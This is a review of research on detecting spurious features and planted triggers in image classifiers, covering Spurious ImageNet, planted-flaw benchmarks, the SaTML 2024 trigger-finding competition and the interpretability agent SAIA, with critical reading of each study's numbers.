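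Neural PCA's count is lower partly because its criteria are stricter. It found features that the other searches missed, such as feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus for "koala". But because it looks for differences within a class, it may overlook a feature that is equally strong in almost every photograph. Ranking units by their average contribution is better suited to finding such features.

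To confirm the harm, Neuhaus and colleagues searched OpenImages, a separate collection of nine million photographs, for images with high values of αₗ. They selected 100 features, each from a different class, and collected 75 photographs for each feature. Two people had to agree that each photograph showed the feature and not the class object, and at least two of four classifiers had to assign it to the class anyway. These photographs make up the dataset *Spurious ImageNet*.

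Each network's score is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a real test image of the class receives a higher class probability than one of these photographs. A network that ignored the spurious features should score close to 1. The table gives the mean AUC over the 100 classes before and after a correction called SpuFix. ViT-B and VOLO-D5 are vision transformers, and ImageNet-21k is a larger version of ImageNet with many more classes.

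| Network | Training data | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 | 0.925 |

A score of 0.803 means that ConvNeXt-L ranks the wrong photograph higher in about one comparison in five. For example, it assigns a higher probability of "hummingbird" to a photograph without a hummingbird than to a photograph of one. Training first on ImageNet-21k helps, perhaps because that dataset has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders. Even with this pretraining, networks tend to classify American flags as "flagpole" and shop fronts as "bookshop".

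The scores don't measure how often a network would misclassify an ordinary photograph of a feeder, because the photographs in the dataset were selected partly for fooling classifiers. This also puts the four classifiers used in the selection at a disadvantage compared to other networks.

SpuFix needs no retraining. It subtracts the positive contribution of every component marked as spurious from the class logit:

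fₖ(x) − Σₗ max(αₗ(x), 0)

For one photograph of a feeder without a bird, the adversarially trained network gave "hummingbird" a probability of 94%, and the feeder component contributed 5.7 to the logit. Removing this contribution divides the odds by e^5.7, or about 300, which lowers the probability to about 5%. To correct another network, SpuFix finds the direction in that network's last layer that varies most closely with αₗ over the class's training images.

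The large improvement for the adversarially trained network is partly expected, because the dataset consists of photographs with a high αₗ and SpuFix subtracts αₗ. The gains for the other networks in the table, 0.003 to 0.025, are better evidence of how well the correction transfers. The correction changed their accuracy on ImageNet by no more than 0.1 points. *Corner Cases* (2025) notes that researchers know less about how well such corrections work when the size and position of the object vary.

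### Removing a feature and showing it alone

Adding noise to the fingers tests whether the network needs them to recognise a band aid, while a photograph of a feeder without a bird tests whether the feeder is enough for the network to predict "hummingbird". A network can fail either test and pass the other. Suppose the highest logit of any other class is 8. If a bird contributes 6 to the "hummingbird" logit and a feeder contributes 4, the network needs both to predict the class. Removing the feeder changes the prediction, but a feeder alone does not trigger the class. If the bird contributes 10 and the feeder 9, either is enough, so removing the feeder leaves the prediction unchanged even though the feeder is a harmful spurious feature.

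In the second case, the removal test would still reveal the reliance if the tester recorded the logit, which falls by 9, and not just the accuracy. Even then, it would not reveal the harm. Neuhaus and colleagues likewise object that Salient ImageNet leaves it unclear whether its spurious features alone can trigger a class. Their own dataset, however, covers only false positives. Someone auditing a classifier needs both tests unless only one kind of error matters in its intended use.

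Real photographs avoid the artefacts of noise and masks, but they don't isolate the feature. Many of the OpenImages photographs that Neuhaus and colleagues found for "hummingbird" show red flowers instead of feeders, and the image generated for the component also has features of red flowers. Feeders have parts that imitate flowers, so the network may respond to something they share. "Bird feeder" would then be too narrow a description, even though photographs of feeders trigger the class.

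### Does adversarial training increase reliance on spurious features?

All these searches examine the units of an adversarially trained network, but most networks in use are trained normally. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training makes a network rely more on spurious features. If so, the searches may find features that a normally trained network hardly uses.

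Their argument starts from a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features, where only the core features determine the correct value. They show that the loss under attack is

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²

Here σ² is the ordinary squared error, ε is the size of the attack, θ is the list of weights, c₁ = √(2/π) and c₂ = 1 − c₁². If the attack's Euclidean length is limited, ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. If the largest change to any single feature is limited, ‖θ‖ is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

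Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature are nearly equal in every training image. A model that gives the core feature a weight of 1 and ignores the spurious one has a weight vector of Euclidean length 1, so an attack of size ε can shift its prediction by ε. A model that gives each feature a weight of ½ has a weight vector of length 0.71, and the same attack can shift its prediction by only 0.71ε because the attacker has to split the perturbation between the two features. The ordinary error is almost the same for both models, so adversarial training favours the one that uses the spurious feature.

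With a limit on the largest change, the weights sum to 1 in both models, so there is no such advantage. But if the spurious feature has values three times as large, a weight of ⅓ on that feature alone gives nearly the same predictions, and the attack can shift them by only ε/3, so adversarial training favours the spurious feature again.

To test this on real networks, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi compared twenty adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on five benchmarks. The adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds, especially those trained against attacks limited in Euclidean length. The network used for Barlow and Salient ImageNet was trained against such attacks.

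Other results also support this, though less clearly. Adversarially trained networks have the lowest scores on Spurious ImageNet, but their accuracy on ImageNet itself is also much lower (about 57%, compared with 81% or more for the others), and one of them was used to help select the photographs. *Spuriosity Rankings* contradicts itself. In the introduction, Moayeri and colleagues describe adversarially trained networks as the least biased and CLIP as the most biased, but in the results section they report that adversarially trained networks do unusually badly without the spurious features and CLIP does unusually well. The results section is probably correct, since it agrees with the earlier study that both passages cite.

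*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports exceptions. Wang and colleagues train a linear classifier, use it to alter the training data adversarially, and train a second classifier on the result. When the attack limits the largest change and the spurious correlation is only moderate, the second classifier relies less on the spurious feature than the first. With a very strong correlation, this happens only if the core feature is easier to separate than the spurious one. They tested the theory on synthetic data. The exceptions give little reason to expect less reliance on spurious features in the networks used in most of these searches, because those networks were trained with the other kind of attack.

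The mismatch can cause two kinds of error. The first is a false alarm, in which the adversarially trained network relies on a background that the audited network ignores. Testing the audited network can correct this. Singla and Feizi tested an ordinary ResNet-50, and at least one ordinary classifier misclassified each photograph in Neuhaus and colleagues' dataset. The second error is a missed pattern, which is harder to correct. An ordinary network may use a faint but predictive pattern, such as the traces of a particular camera, that adversarial training has made useless to the other network. No unit will then represent the pattern, so it never reaches the list of candidates.

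### Deleting patches from vision transformers

*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, April 2026) presents a method that avoids this mismatch by examining the audited network directly. A vision transformer represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers called a token. It can process any number of tokens, so a tester can delete a patch instead of covering it with black or noise. The method deletes patches in this way to find which parts of an image affect the network's answer.

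Their network, ViT-B/16, divides an image into 196 patches. They delete one patch at a time and measure how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then compare patches inside and outside the bounding box, a rectangle that people have drawn around the object. The *maximum token spuriosity index* is

(largest fall from deleting a patch outside the box) / (largest fall from deleting a patch inside the box)

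If deleting a watermark lowers the probability by 0.3 and deleting any patch on the object lowers it by at most 0.1, the index is 3. A second index uses the average drop instead of the largest.

Kang and colleagues compared three versions of ViT-B/16. One had ordinary training with labels, while the other two, DINO and MAE, first learned from images without labels. On 26,317 ImageNet validation images that all three classified correctly, the mean of the maximum index was 0.64 for ordinary training, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. But "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" were the three classes with the highest index in all three networks. This fits the claim in *Spuriosity Rankings* that the data largely determine which classes are affected, while the training method can change how strong the effect is.

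The result for "space bar" agrees with Salient ImageNet, where all five units were spurious and noise on the keys cut accuracy by 46.15 points. The labels contribute to the problem, because ImageNet has almost identical photographs under "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". The results for pucks and ping-pong balls are harder to interpret. If a box covers 10 of the 196 patches and every patch is equally likely to be the most influential, that patch will lie outside the box 95% of the time. The index would be above 1 for most small objects, even in a network with no tendency to use the background. Kang and colleagues regard the high values for small objects as evidence that the index detects spurious features better there, but this effect may explain some of the increase.

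Deleting one patch also underestimates the influence of features that cover a large area. If water fills half of an otter photograph, deleting one patch leaves plenty of water for the network to use. The method is better suited to small features such as watermarks, and it did find some that influenced the answer more than the object did. Deleting all the patches outside the box at once would be a better test for water.

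No one has to label units for this method, since ImageNet already has bounding boxes. But the index doesn't show which feature caused a high value, so Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred images to find out. In sports classes, for example, the networks often focused on the people instead of the ball or other object. "Basketball" is among the ten classes with the highest index for both ordinary training and MAE. This supports the suspicion that networks recognise the class partly by its players, though it doesn't show whether the cue is their skin, their uniforms or something else.

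The three training methods date from 2020 to 2022, and the comparison by Neuhaus and colleagues ends in 2023, so neither study shows how much the newest vision models rely on the same features.

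## Tests on networks with planted flaws

The searches of ImageNet found several hundred spurious features, but nobody knows how many they missed because no complete list exists. A *planted flaw* is a false association that researchers put into a network so that they can score a detection method against a known answer.

Because researchers know which flaws they planted, they can measure three things. The detection rate is the share of planted flaws that a method finds. The false alarm rate is how often it reports a flaw in a network that does not have it. The third measure is how often people find a flaw without being told what to look for, as is usual when auditing a classifier.

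False alarms matter because most candidates are harmless. Suppose an auditor examines 1,000 class-feature pairs, 100 of which are shortcuts. A method with an 80% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate flags 80 of the shortcuts but also 180 harmless pairs, so fewer than a third of its warnings are correct.

### A tag, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues planted flaws in networks to resolve a conflict in the literature. Several papers show explanation methods exposing a shortcut, but people in user studies struggle to find shortcuts with the same kinds of methods. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

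They trained networks on X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In the flawed networks, one of three signals indicated one class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they calculated

score = P(h(x + signal) = k | h(x) ≠ k)

where h is the network and k is the class that goes with the signal. If 200 X-rays receive some other label and 180 of them switch to k once the tag is added, the score is 0.9. A network counted as flawed above 0.85 and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class. The normal networks may still have learned other spurious features from the data, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge.

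The tests compared three families of methods. Feature attribution produces heatmaps, and the tests included four gradient-based versions: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. Concept activation (TCAV) trains a probe on example images of a named concept and measures how much the class logit rises when the activations move in the probe's direction. Training-point ranking estimates how the loss on a test image would change if a particular training image had been given more weight, and lists the training images with the largest effect.

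### Heatmaps that mark the tag either way

Each signal occupies a known area, so the ideal heatmap for a flawed network marks only that area. Adebayo and colleagues compared the real heatmaps with the ideal one using a visual similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays.

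| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, flawed network against ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, normal network against ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| No tag in the X-ray, flawed against normal network | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur, flawed network against ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four methods mark the tag fairly well when the network relies on it (first row) and only somewhat less well when the network ignores it (second row). On the dog photographs, the plain gradient even scored higher for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A person who sees a highlighted tag therefore learns little about whether the network uses it.

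The third row covers the engineer who has only X-rays without a tag. A high value means that the flawed network's heatmaps look normal, so they don't reveal the flaw. Only Guided Backprop has a high value, yet Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods reveals an unknown signal. The numbers alone do not establish this conclusion, but it is reasonable. Heatmaps from two normal networks might also have a similarity of only 0.37, and the paper does not report that baseline. The engineer also has no normal network to compare with, so a heatmap would have to look wrong by itself to reveal the flaw.

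All four methods seem to fail on the blur, even when the tester knows about it. But an appendix table appears to give values between 0.49 and 0.92 for the same comparison on hand X-rays. These would count as moderate to high similarity, so the failure on blur is less certain than the paper suggests.

### Known and unknown signals

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the tester supplied them as concepts, but it did not detect the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the tester supplied only the anatomical concepts that an expert would think of testing, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of the flawed and the normal networks.

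Training-point ranking has the same limitation. If the test X-ray has a tag, the top-ranked training images tend to have tags too, but the tester must first choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the images share. A common check on such rankings is whether the top training images belong to the test image's class. The flawed networks scored better on this check, so a tester who relied on it would trust them more.

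One way to avoid the problem is to let a program propose the concepts. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method called ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend each of a set of dog-breed classifiers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. Only one of the two groups knew that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table gives the median ratings.

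| Explanation shown | Not told, normal network | Not told, flawed network | Told, normal network | Told, flawed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who knew about possible spurious signals and saw TCAV results rejected the flawed network. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method works for people who have not been told about such signals, but this depends on counting a median rating of 3 as a failure. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, uninformed people still rated the flawed network a point lower than the normal one, whereas people without explanations rated both the same. These two methods made people more cautious about the flawed network, though not enough to reject it. Training-point ranking lowered the ratings of both networks, so it made people more distrustful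 without helping them detect the flaw.

The results explain why explanation methods look better in published examples than in user studies. A researcher who already suspects the tag chooses an image that contains it, asks about the right class, and sees the tag highlighted. Anyone else would first have to think of the tag, which is the difficult step.

### Looking for the flaw in the training images

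A heatmap of a test image cannot mark a tag that is not in the picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, therefore compute heatmaps of training images. They first score each training image x′ by how similar its effect on the network is to that of the test image x:

s(x, x′) = cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x′))

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights. If the score is high, a training step that lowers the loss on x′ also tends to lower it on x. The heatmap shows how strongly each pixel of x′ affects the score.

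To check the method, the researchers kept the 20% of pixels in a training image that the heatmap ranked highest, replaced the rest with an average colour and trained the network for one more step on the altered image. The loss on the test image fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of pixels instead, it rose by 0.083. The difference is well outside the reported margin of error, but that margin is probably too narrow because the 1,000 pairs of images include only 50 different test images.

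They trained a network to tell sheep from cows and planted a flaw by adding a red square to the training photographs of sheep. The network misclassified many ordinary photographs of sheep as cows because they lacked the square. For one such photograph, the usual heatmap highlighted the sheep, while the heatmap of the most influential training image highlighted the square. A user could therefore discover the square without already suspecting it. But this is a single example, and the ranking of training images adds little to the evidence. If every training photograph of a sheep has the square, any sheep at the top of the ranking will have it too, so only the heatmap points to the flaw.

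In a larger experiment on CIFAR-10, Bacha and George put a coloured patch on 0% to 100% of the training photographs of dogs, in 17 steps. They then added the patch to test photographs of ships and computed heatmaps of the training images that contributed most to the errors. As the patch became more common in training, the network misclassified more ships as dogs, and more of the strongest heatmap pixels fell on the patch. The heatmaps therefore track how much the network relies on the patch. However, the researchers had put the patch on the ships themselves, so this part of the study tests detection of a known signal.

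### Twelve planted triggers

Prototypes and attacks do not need a photograph that contains the flaw, which should be an advantage when the flaw is unknown. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, using a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They planted twelve associations between a *trigger*, such as a fork, and an unrelated class, such as "cicada". The network's overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary test set would hardly reveal the change.

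| Type of trigger | Triggers and false answers | How often the trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| Patch inserted in the picture | Smiley → bullfrog; clownfish → albatross; green star on a wallet → orangutan; strawberry on a red wolf → goose | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole picture | Jaguar → vizsla; elephant skin → ice cream; jellybeans on a piggy bank → ruler; wood grain on a ladle → capuchin | 82–100% |
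| Natural object in the scene | Fork → cicada; apple → bucket; sandwich → cellphone; doughnut → spoonbill | 31–43% |

The rates come from *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), which reports a later contest on the same network. They differ slightly from the 2023 paper, which reports that all but one of the natural triggers worked at least 40% of the time. In the later figures, only the doughnut trigger worked that often.

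Casper and colleagues first tested 16 feature attribution tools on pictures that contained one of the patches, which gave the tools an advantage. They measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's true position, and compared the results with those of an edge detector, which outlines sharp boundaries in a picture without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the picture after another and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. This result may explain why the heatmaps in the study of hospital tags marked the tag even when the network ignored it. Lettering has sharp edges, and some of these methods may largely respond to edges.

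The main test involved nine tools that create or select images without access to the trigger. Four were forms of feature visualisation, aimed at either the logit of the false answer or ten inner units closely associated with it. Three built attacks: TABOR (a method for reconstructing hidden triggers), adversarial patches, and feature-level attacks that alter an image generator's activations. Casper and colleagues added two more. One trains the generator itself to produce many different patches quickly, and the other, SNAFUE, searches for natural images that resemble successful synthetic patches.

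For each trigger, people saw ten images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. A hundred people took the survey for each of the nine tools, and another hundred saw the images from all nine, for a total of 1,000 people. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. With the best tool, people chose correctly 49% of the time. If everyone who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% of answers came from people who did recognise it.

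Both kinds of feature-level attack did best on average, along with SNAFUE and one form of feature visualisation. TABOR and the standard form of feature visualisation, which adjusts the strengths of wave patterns, showed no convincing sign of success. The successful form of visualisation also maximised the logit, but used a small network to draw the image. How a tool constructs its images can therefore matter as much as whether it produces prototypes or attacks. Finer comparisons are unreliable because, with 100 people per survey, the difference between two tools on one trigger has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points.

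Images of the inner units helped people less than images of the logit. Casper and colleagues suggest that several units together recognise a trigger, and that many of the chosen units respond to things unrelated to it. Other searches that examine units one at a time, such as the one behind Salient ImageNet, could have the same problems.

No tool helped people find the style triggers, although these triggers worked about as reliably as the patches. Most of the tools search for an object or a pattern in one place, while a style changes the texture of the whole picture. Combining the images from all nine tools gave the best results, though not by a statistically significant margin.

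The survey was easier than a real audit. The tools received the false answer in advance, along with the source class when the trigger worked on only one class, whereas an auditor would have to search 1,000 classes. The list of eight options always contained the trigger, so a vague image with a few prongs might be enough for someone to choose "fork". The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms. The survey included no images made from an unmodified network, which could have shown how often people still picked a trigger with confidence, and it had no "none of these" option.

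### Four secret triggers

In the competition, entrants had to guess four more natural triggers that Casper and colleagues had planted in the network and kept secret. Entrants could use any method but had no list of options to choose from. The table shows the five entries, with correct guesses in italics.

| Method | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
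|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | *Spoon* | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | *Spoon* | Basket | *Chair* | *Potted plant* |
| TextCAVs | *Spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Potted plant* |
| RFLA-Gen2 | *Wooden spoon* | *Carrot* | *Chair* | *Flowerpot* |

Fifteen of the twenty guesses were right, which is impressive because the entrants had no list to choose from. They could, however, practise on the twelve known triggers in the same network. RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of the generator-based attack, also set a new record in the eight-option survey. The style triggers remained hard to find.

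TextCAVs looks for words that describe the trigger instead of producing images. It uses CLIP to convert the name of a concept into a direction in the network's activations, so the tester needs no example pictures. It then measures the network's sensitivity to thousands of words and compares the results with those for an ordinary ImageNet network. If only the altered network is sensitive to a word, that word probably describes the trigger. RFLA-Gen2 also uses differences between the altered network and a clean one.

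Both entries with four correct guesses therefore had a reference that auditors lack when looking for natural shortcuts. If every network trained on ImageNet learns to associate feeders with hummingbirds, comparing two of them will not reveal the shortcut. An auditor could compare networks trained on different data, but those networks would also differ in many other ways.

Tagade and Rumbelow had to change Prototype Generation for the contest because maximising the logit mostly produced the ordinary features of the class and hid the trigger. Those features often dominated even with a different objective, and Tagade and Rumbelow warn that the method may be hard to use for finding triggers at scale.

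SNAFUE may have found only one trigger partly because it discards images that the network already associates with the target class. It would therefore discard a photograph of a carrot that the network classifies as "drum".

One of its wrong guesses was boxing gloves, but the network may well rely on them, since they probably appear in many photographs of punching bags. The answer key contains only the planted flaws, so a method gets no credit for finding a natural shortcut.

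### Does a planted flaw resemble a natural shortcut?

When researchers plant a flaw, they know what causes the resulting errors. They know that the fork makes the network classify an image as "cicada", whereas they have to infer the role of feeders or jerseys. Planted flaws can also closely resemble natural shortcuts. Casper and colleagues compare the fork trigger to the association between forks and food that any network trained on ImageNet learns. The hospital tag resembles a tag that nobody planted, the source tag that Lapuschkin and colleagues found on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC.

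However, planted flaws tend to be stronger than natural ones. Casper and colleagues note that planting usually creates a very strong association, so triggers may be much easier to find than real bugs. In the study of hospital tags, a network counted as flawed only if it changed its answer at least 85% of the time, whereas many natural shortcuts only shift the logits. But the natural-object triggers are not especially strong, and in the competition, stronger triggers were not clearly easier to find. The chair worked only 17.6% of the time and four of five entries found it, while the potted plant worked 40% of the time and three found it. Four triggers are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that methods can find weaker associations too.

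Planted flaws are also easier to recognize and tell apart than natural spurious features. A person who sees fork prongs in a prototype of "cicada" knows at once that something is wrong, but may not question water in a prototype of "otter" because it looks reasonable. Natural spurious features can blend into one another, as with the feeders that have parts shaped like red flowers. Two of the competition methods, FEUD and RFLA-Gen2, take advantage of planted triggers being unrelated to the target class by discouraging images that resemble that class. This helps to isolate the trigger but could remove a spurious feature that normally accompanies the object. A tool tuned to do well on the benchmark might therefore become worse at finding natural spurious features.

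Finally, the triggers appear in only a tiny share of the training photographs and in almost none that an auditor would look at, so methods that select or rank photographs have little chance of finding them. This gives an advantage to tools that create images from scratch. Natural shortcuts are common in their class, because otherwise the network would not learn them as typical signs of it. A method such as PCX or the spuriosity ranking could therefore miss the fork and still be good at finding water behind otters. The tag in the X-rays is closer to a natural shortcut in this respect, since it marked one class throughout training. That test was difficult because the tag was hidden from the person doing it.

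Rarity can also make planted flaws harder to find with methods that do create images. Prototype Generation at first missed the triggers because the class's ordinary features were stronger. If one of those ordinary features had been spurious, the same prototype might have shown it clearly. A method that fails on planted flaws may therefore still find natural shortcuts, so planted flaws can't be treated simply as an easier version of the real problem. Casper and colleagues are similarly cautious about what failure on their benchmark implies.

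A better match would require flaws that vary in strength, in how often they occur and in how plausible they look next to the class. The experiment with patches on 0% to 100% of the dogs varies only how often they occur. Accuracy on dogs without the patch held up until nearly all the training photographs had it, but errors on patched ships began at much lower rates. At the rates in between, the network already had a shortcut that barely affected its accuracy on ordinary dogs. Testing prototypes and attacks on such a series of networks would show how strong a shortcut has to be before each method finds it, and testing them on unmodified networks in the same series would provide the missing false alarm rate.

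## How much of the work can be automated

Stock and Cisse looked through photographs and counted people to gather evidence about the "basketball" class, and they concluded by calling for automated bias detection. SNAFUE later automated the choice of objects to paste into images, but a person still has to identify what the successful ones have in common. Programs can now propose a feature, describe it in words and test whether a network relies on it. Judging whether the feature is spurious is harder to automate, because the answer depends on what people want the label to mean.

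### An agent that runs its own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) introduced SAIA, an agent that carries out the first three steps. An agent is a language model that can run programs and choose its next action based on the results. SAIA uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which accepts images as well as text. SAIA receives a vision model and the name of an object, such as "teddy bear", and works as follows.

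1. Collect images with high scores. SAIA can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that the vision model scores highest for the object, and can ask another model what they have in common.
2. List hypotheses, for example that teddy bears score higher in classrooms.
3. Test them. SAIA writes Python code that generates new images from text prompts or edits existing ones, and records the vision model's score for each.
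4. Revise the list and run more tests, until one sentence describes the result.
5. Evaluate that sentence. A separate copy of the language model turns it into ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All twenty include the object, but only the first ten include the proposed attribute. An image generator draws them and the vision model scores them.
6. Stop if the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart. Otherwise SAIA studies the twenty images and their scores, and starts a new round of hypotheses.

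If a run reaches ten rounds, SAIA returns the description that best matched the vision model's scores, but most runs end after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3, and each takes 10 to 20 minutes. In the teddy bear example, SAIA first concluded that the model favoured educational settings. It revised this hypothesis because pictures of a child interacting with the bear scored highest in the evaluation.

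SAIA begins with words, so nobody has to interpret a unit, as people did in the ImageNet searches described earlier. However, it can only find features that a language model can put into words and an image generator can draw. Unrequested changes by the image editor can also distort the tests in step 3.

SAIA's predecessor, MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, 2024), also runs repeated experiments, but it stops at its first conclusion. To compare the two, Li and colleagues gave MAIA the same tools and language model as SAIA, so any difference in their results should come from the evaluation in steps 5 and 6 and the extra rounds that follow.

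### A benchmark with simulated reliance

To score the two agents, Li and colleagues needed vision models whose reliance on an attribute was known. They built 130 by combining existing detectors instead of training new models. Grounding DINO, which finds objects by name, scores the object. SigLIP, which measures how well an image matches a text, checks for the attribute. When the attribute is a person's age or gender, FairFace checks for it instead.

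The models cover 18 kinds of attribute: five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders, two age groups and a mixed group of states, such as an open umbrella. Thirty models reverse a stereotype. One gives aprons a higher score when a man wears them.

Take a model that prefers birds on beaches, and let s be Grounding DINO's score for the bird. The combined model gives

- s if the picture shows a bird on a beach,
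- (1 − α)s if it shows a bird somewhere else,
- a low random score if it shows no bird.

The parameter α sets the strength of the reliance, but the paper defines it inconsistently. The main text states that the score is multiplied by α and that a higher α means a stronger reliance. These statements conflict, since multiplying a score by 0.9 hardly changes it. An appendix describes α = 1 as "no discount" but reports that accuracy collapses once α exceeds 0.5. Multiplying by 1 − α, as above, fits the results best, because reliance was easier to detect at α = 0.9 than at 0.5. A bird's score of 0.8 would then drop away from the beach to 0.08 if α is 0.9, and to 0.40 if α is 0.5.

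Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three other methods: MAIA, a method that picks the best of ten separate MAIA-style runs, and one that only describes the highest-scoring images. They mainly measured how well a description predicts whether new generated images will score high or low. SAIA's average on this measure improved over the rounds and ended above all three. The measure favours SAIA, because step 5 uses nearly the same test to decide when to stop. The best-of-ten method is the fairest comparison, since it also selects its answer by this measure.

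In a second test, GPT-4 compared SAIA's description of a model and a competing method's description with the true one, and chose the closer of the two. At α = 0.9 it chose SAIA's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the competing method, where 50% would mean no difference. The advantage is modest, but GPT-4 had to choose even when both descriptions were equally good, which moves the result toward 50%. If half of the pairs were ties, GPT-4 would have chosen SAIA's description in about 70% of the others. The test doesn't show how often SAIA was right, because the closer description can still be wrong.

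Another ten models rely on two attributes. Five need both; for example, a bench must be wooden and on a beach. For the other five, either is enough. The table shows the number of models for which each agent found both attributes, one, or neither.

| Models | SAIA: both, one, neither | MAIA: both, one, neither |
|---|---|---|
| Five that need both attributes | 4, 1, 0 | 0, 4, 1 |
| Five for which either is enough | 1, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 3 |

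SAIA therefore found both attributes in four of the five "and" models and one of the five "or" models. Li and colleagues suggest that it did badly on the "or" models because it stops once it has found one attribute, but this cannot explain the three models for which it found neither. A more likely reason is that removing one attribute leaves the score unchanged while the other is present, just as removing a feeder changes nothing if the bird alone is enough for "hummingbird". For the bench that could be either wooden or on a beach, SAIA concluded that the model preferred traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings.

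### What the benchmark leaves out

Li and colleagues simulated the reliance in these models, so every attribute has an exact name that they typed into SigLIP or chose from FairFace's categories. A feature that a network has learned may not match any short phrase, as with the hummingbird feature that responds to both feeders and red flowers. SAIA's instructions also contain hints. They list types of bias to consider, including settings and demographic groups, and give two examples, a preference for white dogs and a preference for surfboards on a beach. "White" and "beach" are two of the 18 attributes in the benchmark.

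The benchmark also cannot test whether SAIA finds harmful spurious features, which trigger a class by themselves. A benchmark model that scores birds higher on beaches never gives an empty beach a high score. Step 5 has the same limitation, because all twenty images include the object. SAIA might correctly report that a classifier scores hummingbirds higher near feeders, yet never test an image of a feeder alone.

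SAIA's descriptions were less accurate for the models that reverse a stereotype. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's biases limit the hypotheses it proposes. Bias in the image generator can also make a reliance harder to find. The researchers tested SAIA on a tie detector that relies on the presence of a man, and secretly replaced "a person" in its prompts with "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. SAIA found the reliance every time, but needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men. If every generated person with a tie is a man, SAIA cannot compare how the detector responds to men and women wearing ties. Even without the replacements, the generator almost always drew a man for "a person wearing a tie".

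SAIA can work around some failures. In another experiment, half of the requests to the image generator produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either changed its approach or ignored the bad images.

### Reliance in trained models

Li and colleagues also applied SAIA to two trained models, CLIP and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 for self-driving cars. They then checked SAIA's conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average scores.

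| Object and attribute | Generated images: with, without | Real photographs: with, without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher in a classroom (CLIP) | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.25, 0.23 |
| Scientist in a traditional laboratory (CLIP) | 0.22, 0.16 | 0.21, 0.17 |
| Biker seen from behind or at 45 degrees (YOLOv8) | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.18, 0.03 |
| Pedestrian at a crosswalk (YOLOv8) | 0.54, 0.33 | 0.49, 0.07 |

All four differences have the same direction in both kinds of image, which suggests that the patterns SAIA found also hold for real photographs. But on real photographs the differences for CLIP are smaller, and the YOLOv8 difference is several times larger for bikers and twice as large for pedestrians. Real photographs away from crosswalks may show pedestrians who are smaller or partly hidden, so the crosswalk may account for only part of the 0.42 gap. Editing the crosswalk out of the same photographs would be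 a stronger test.

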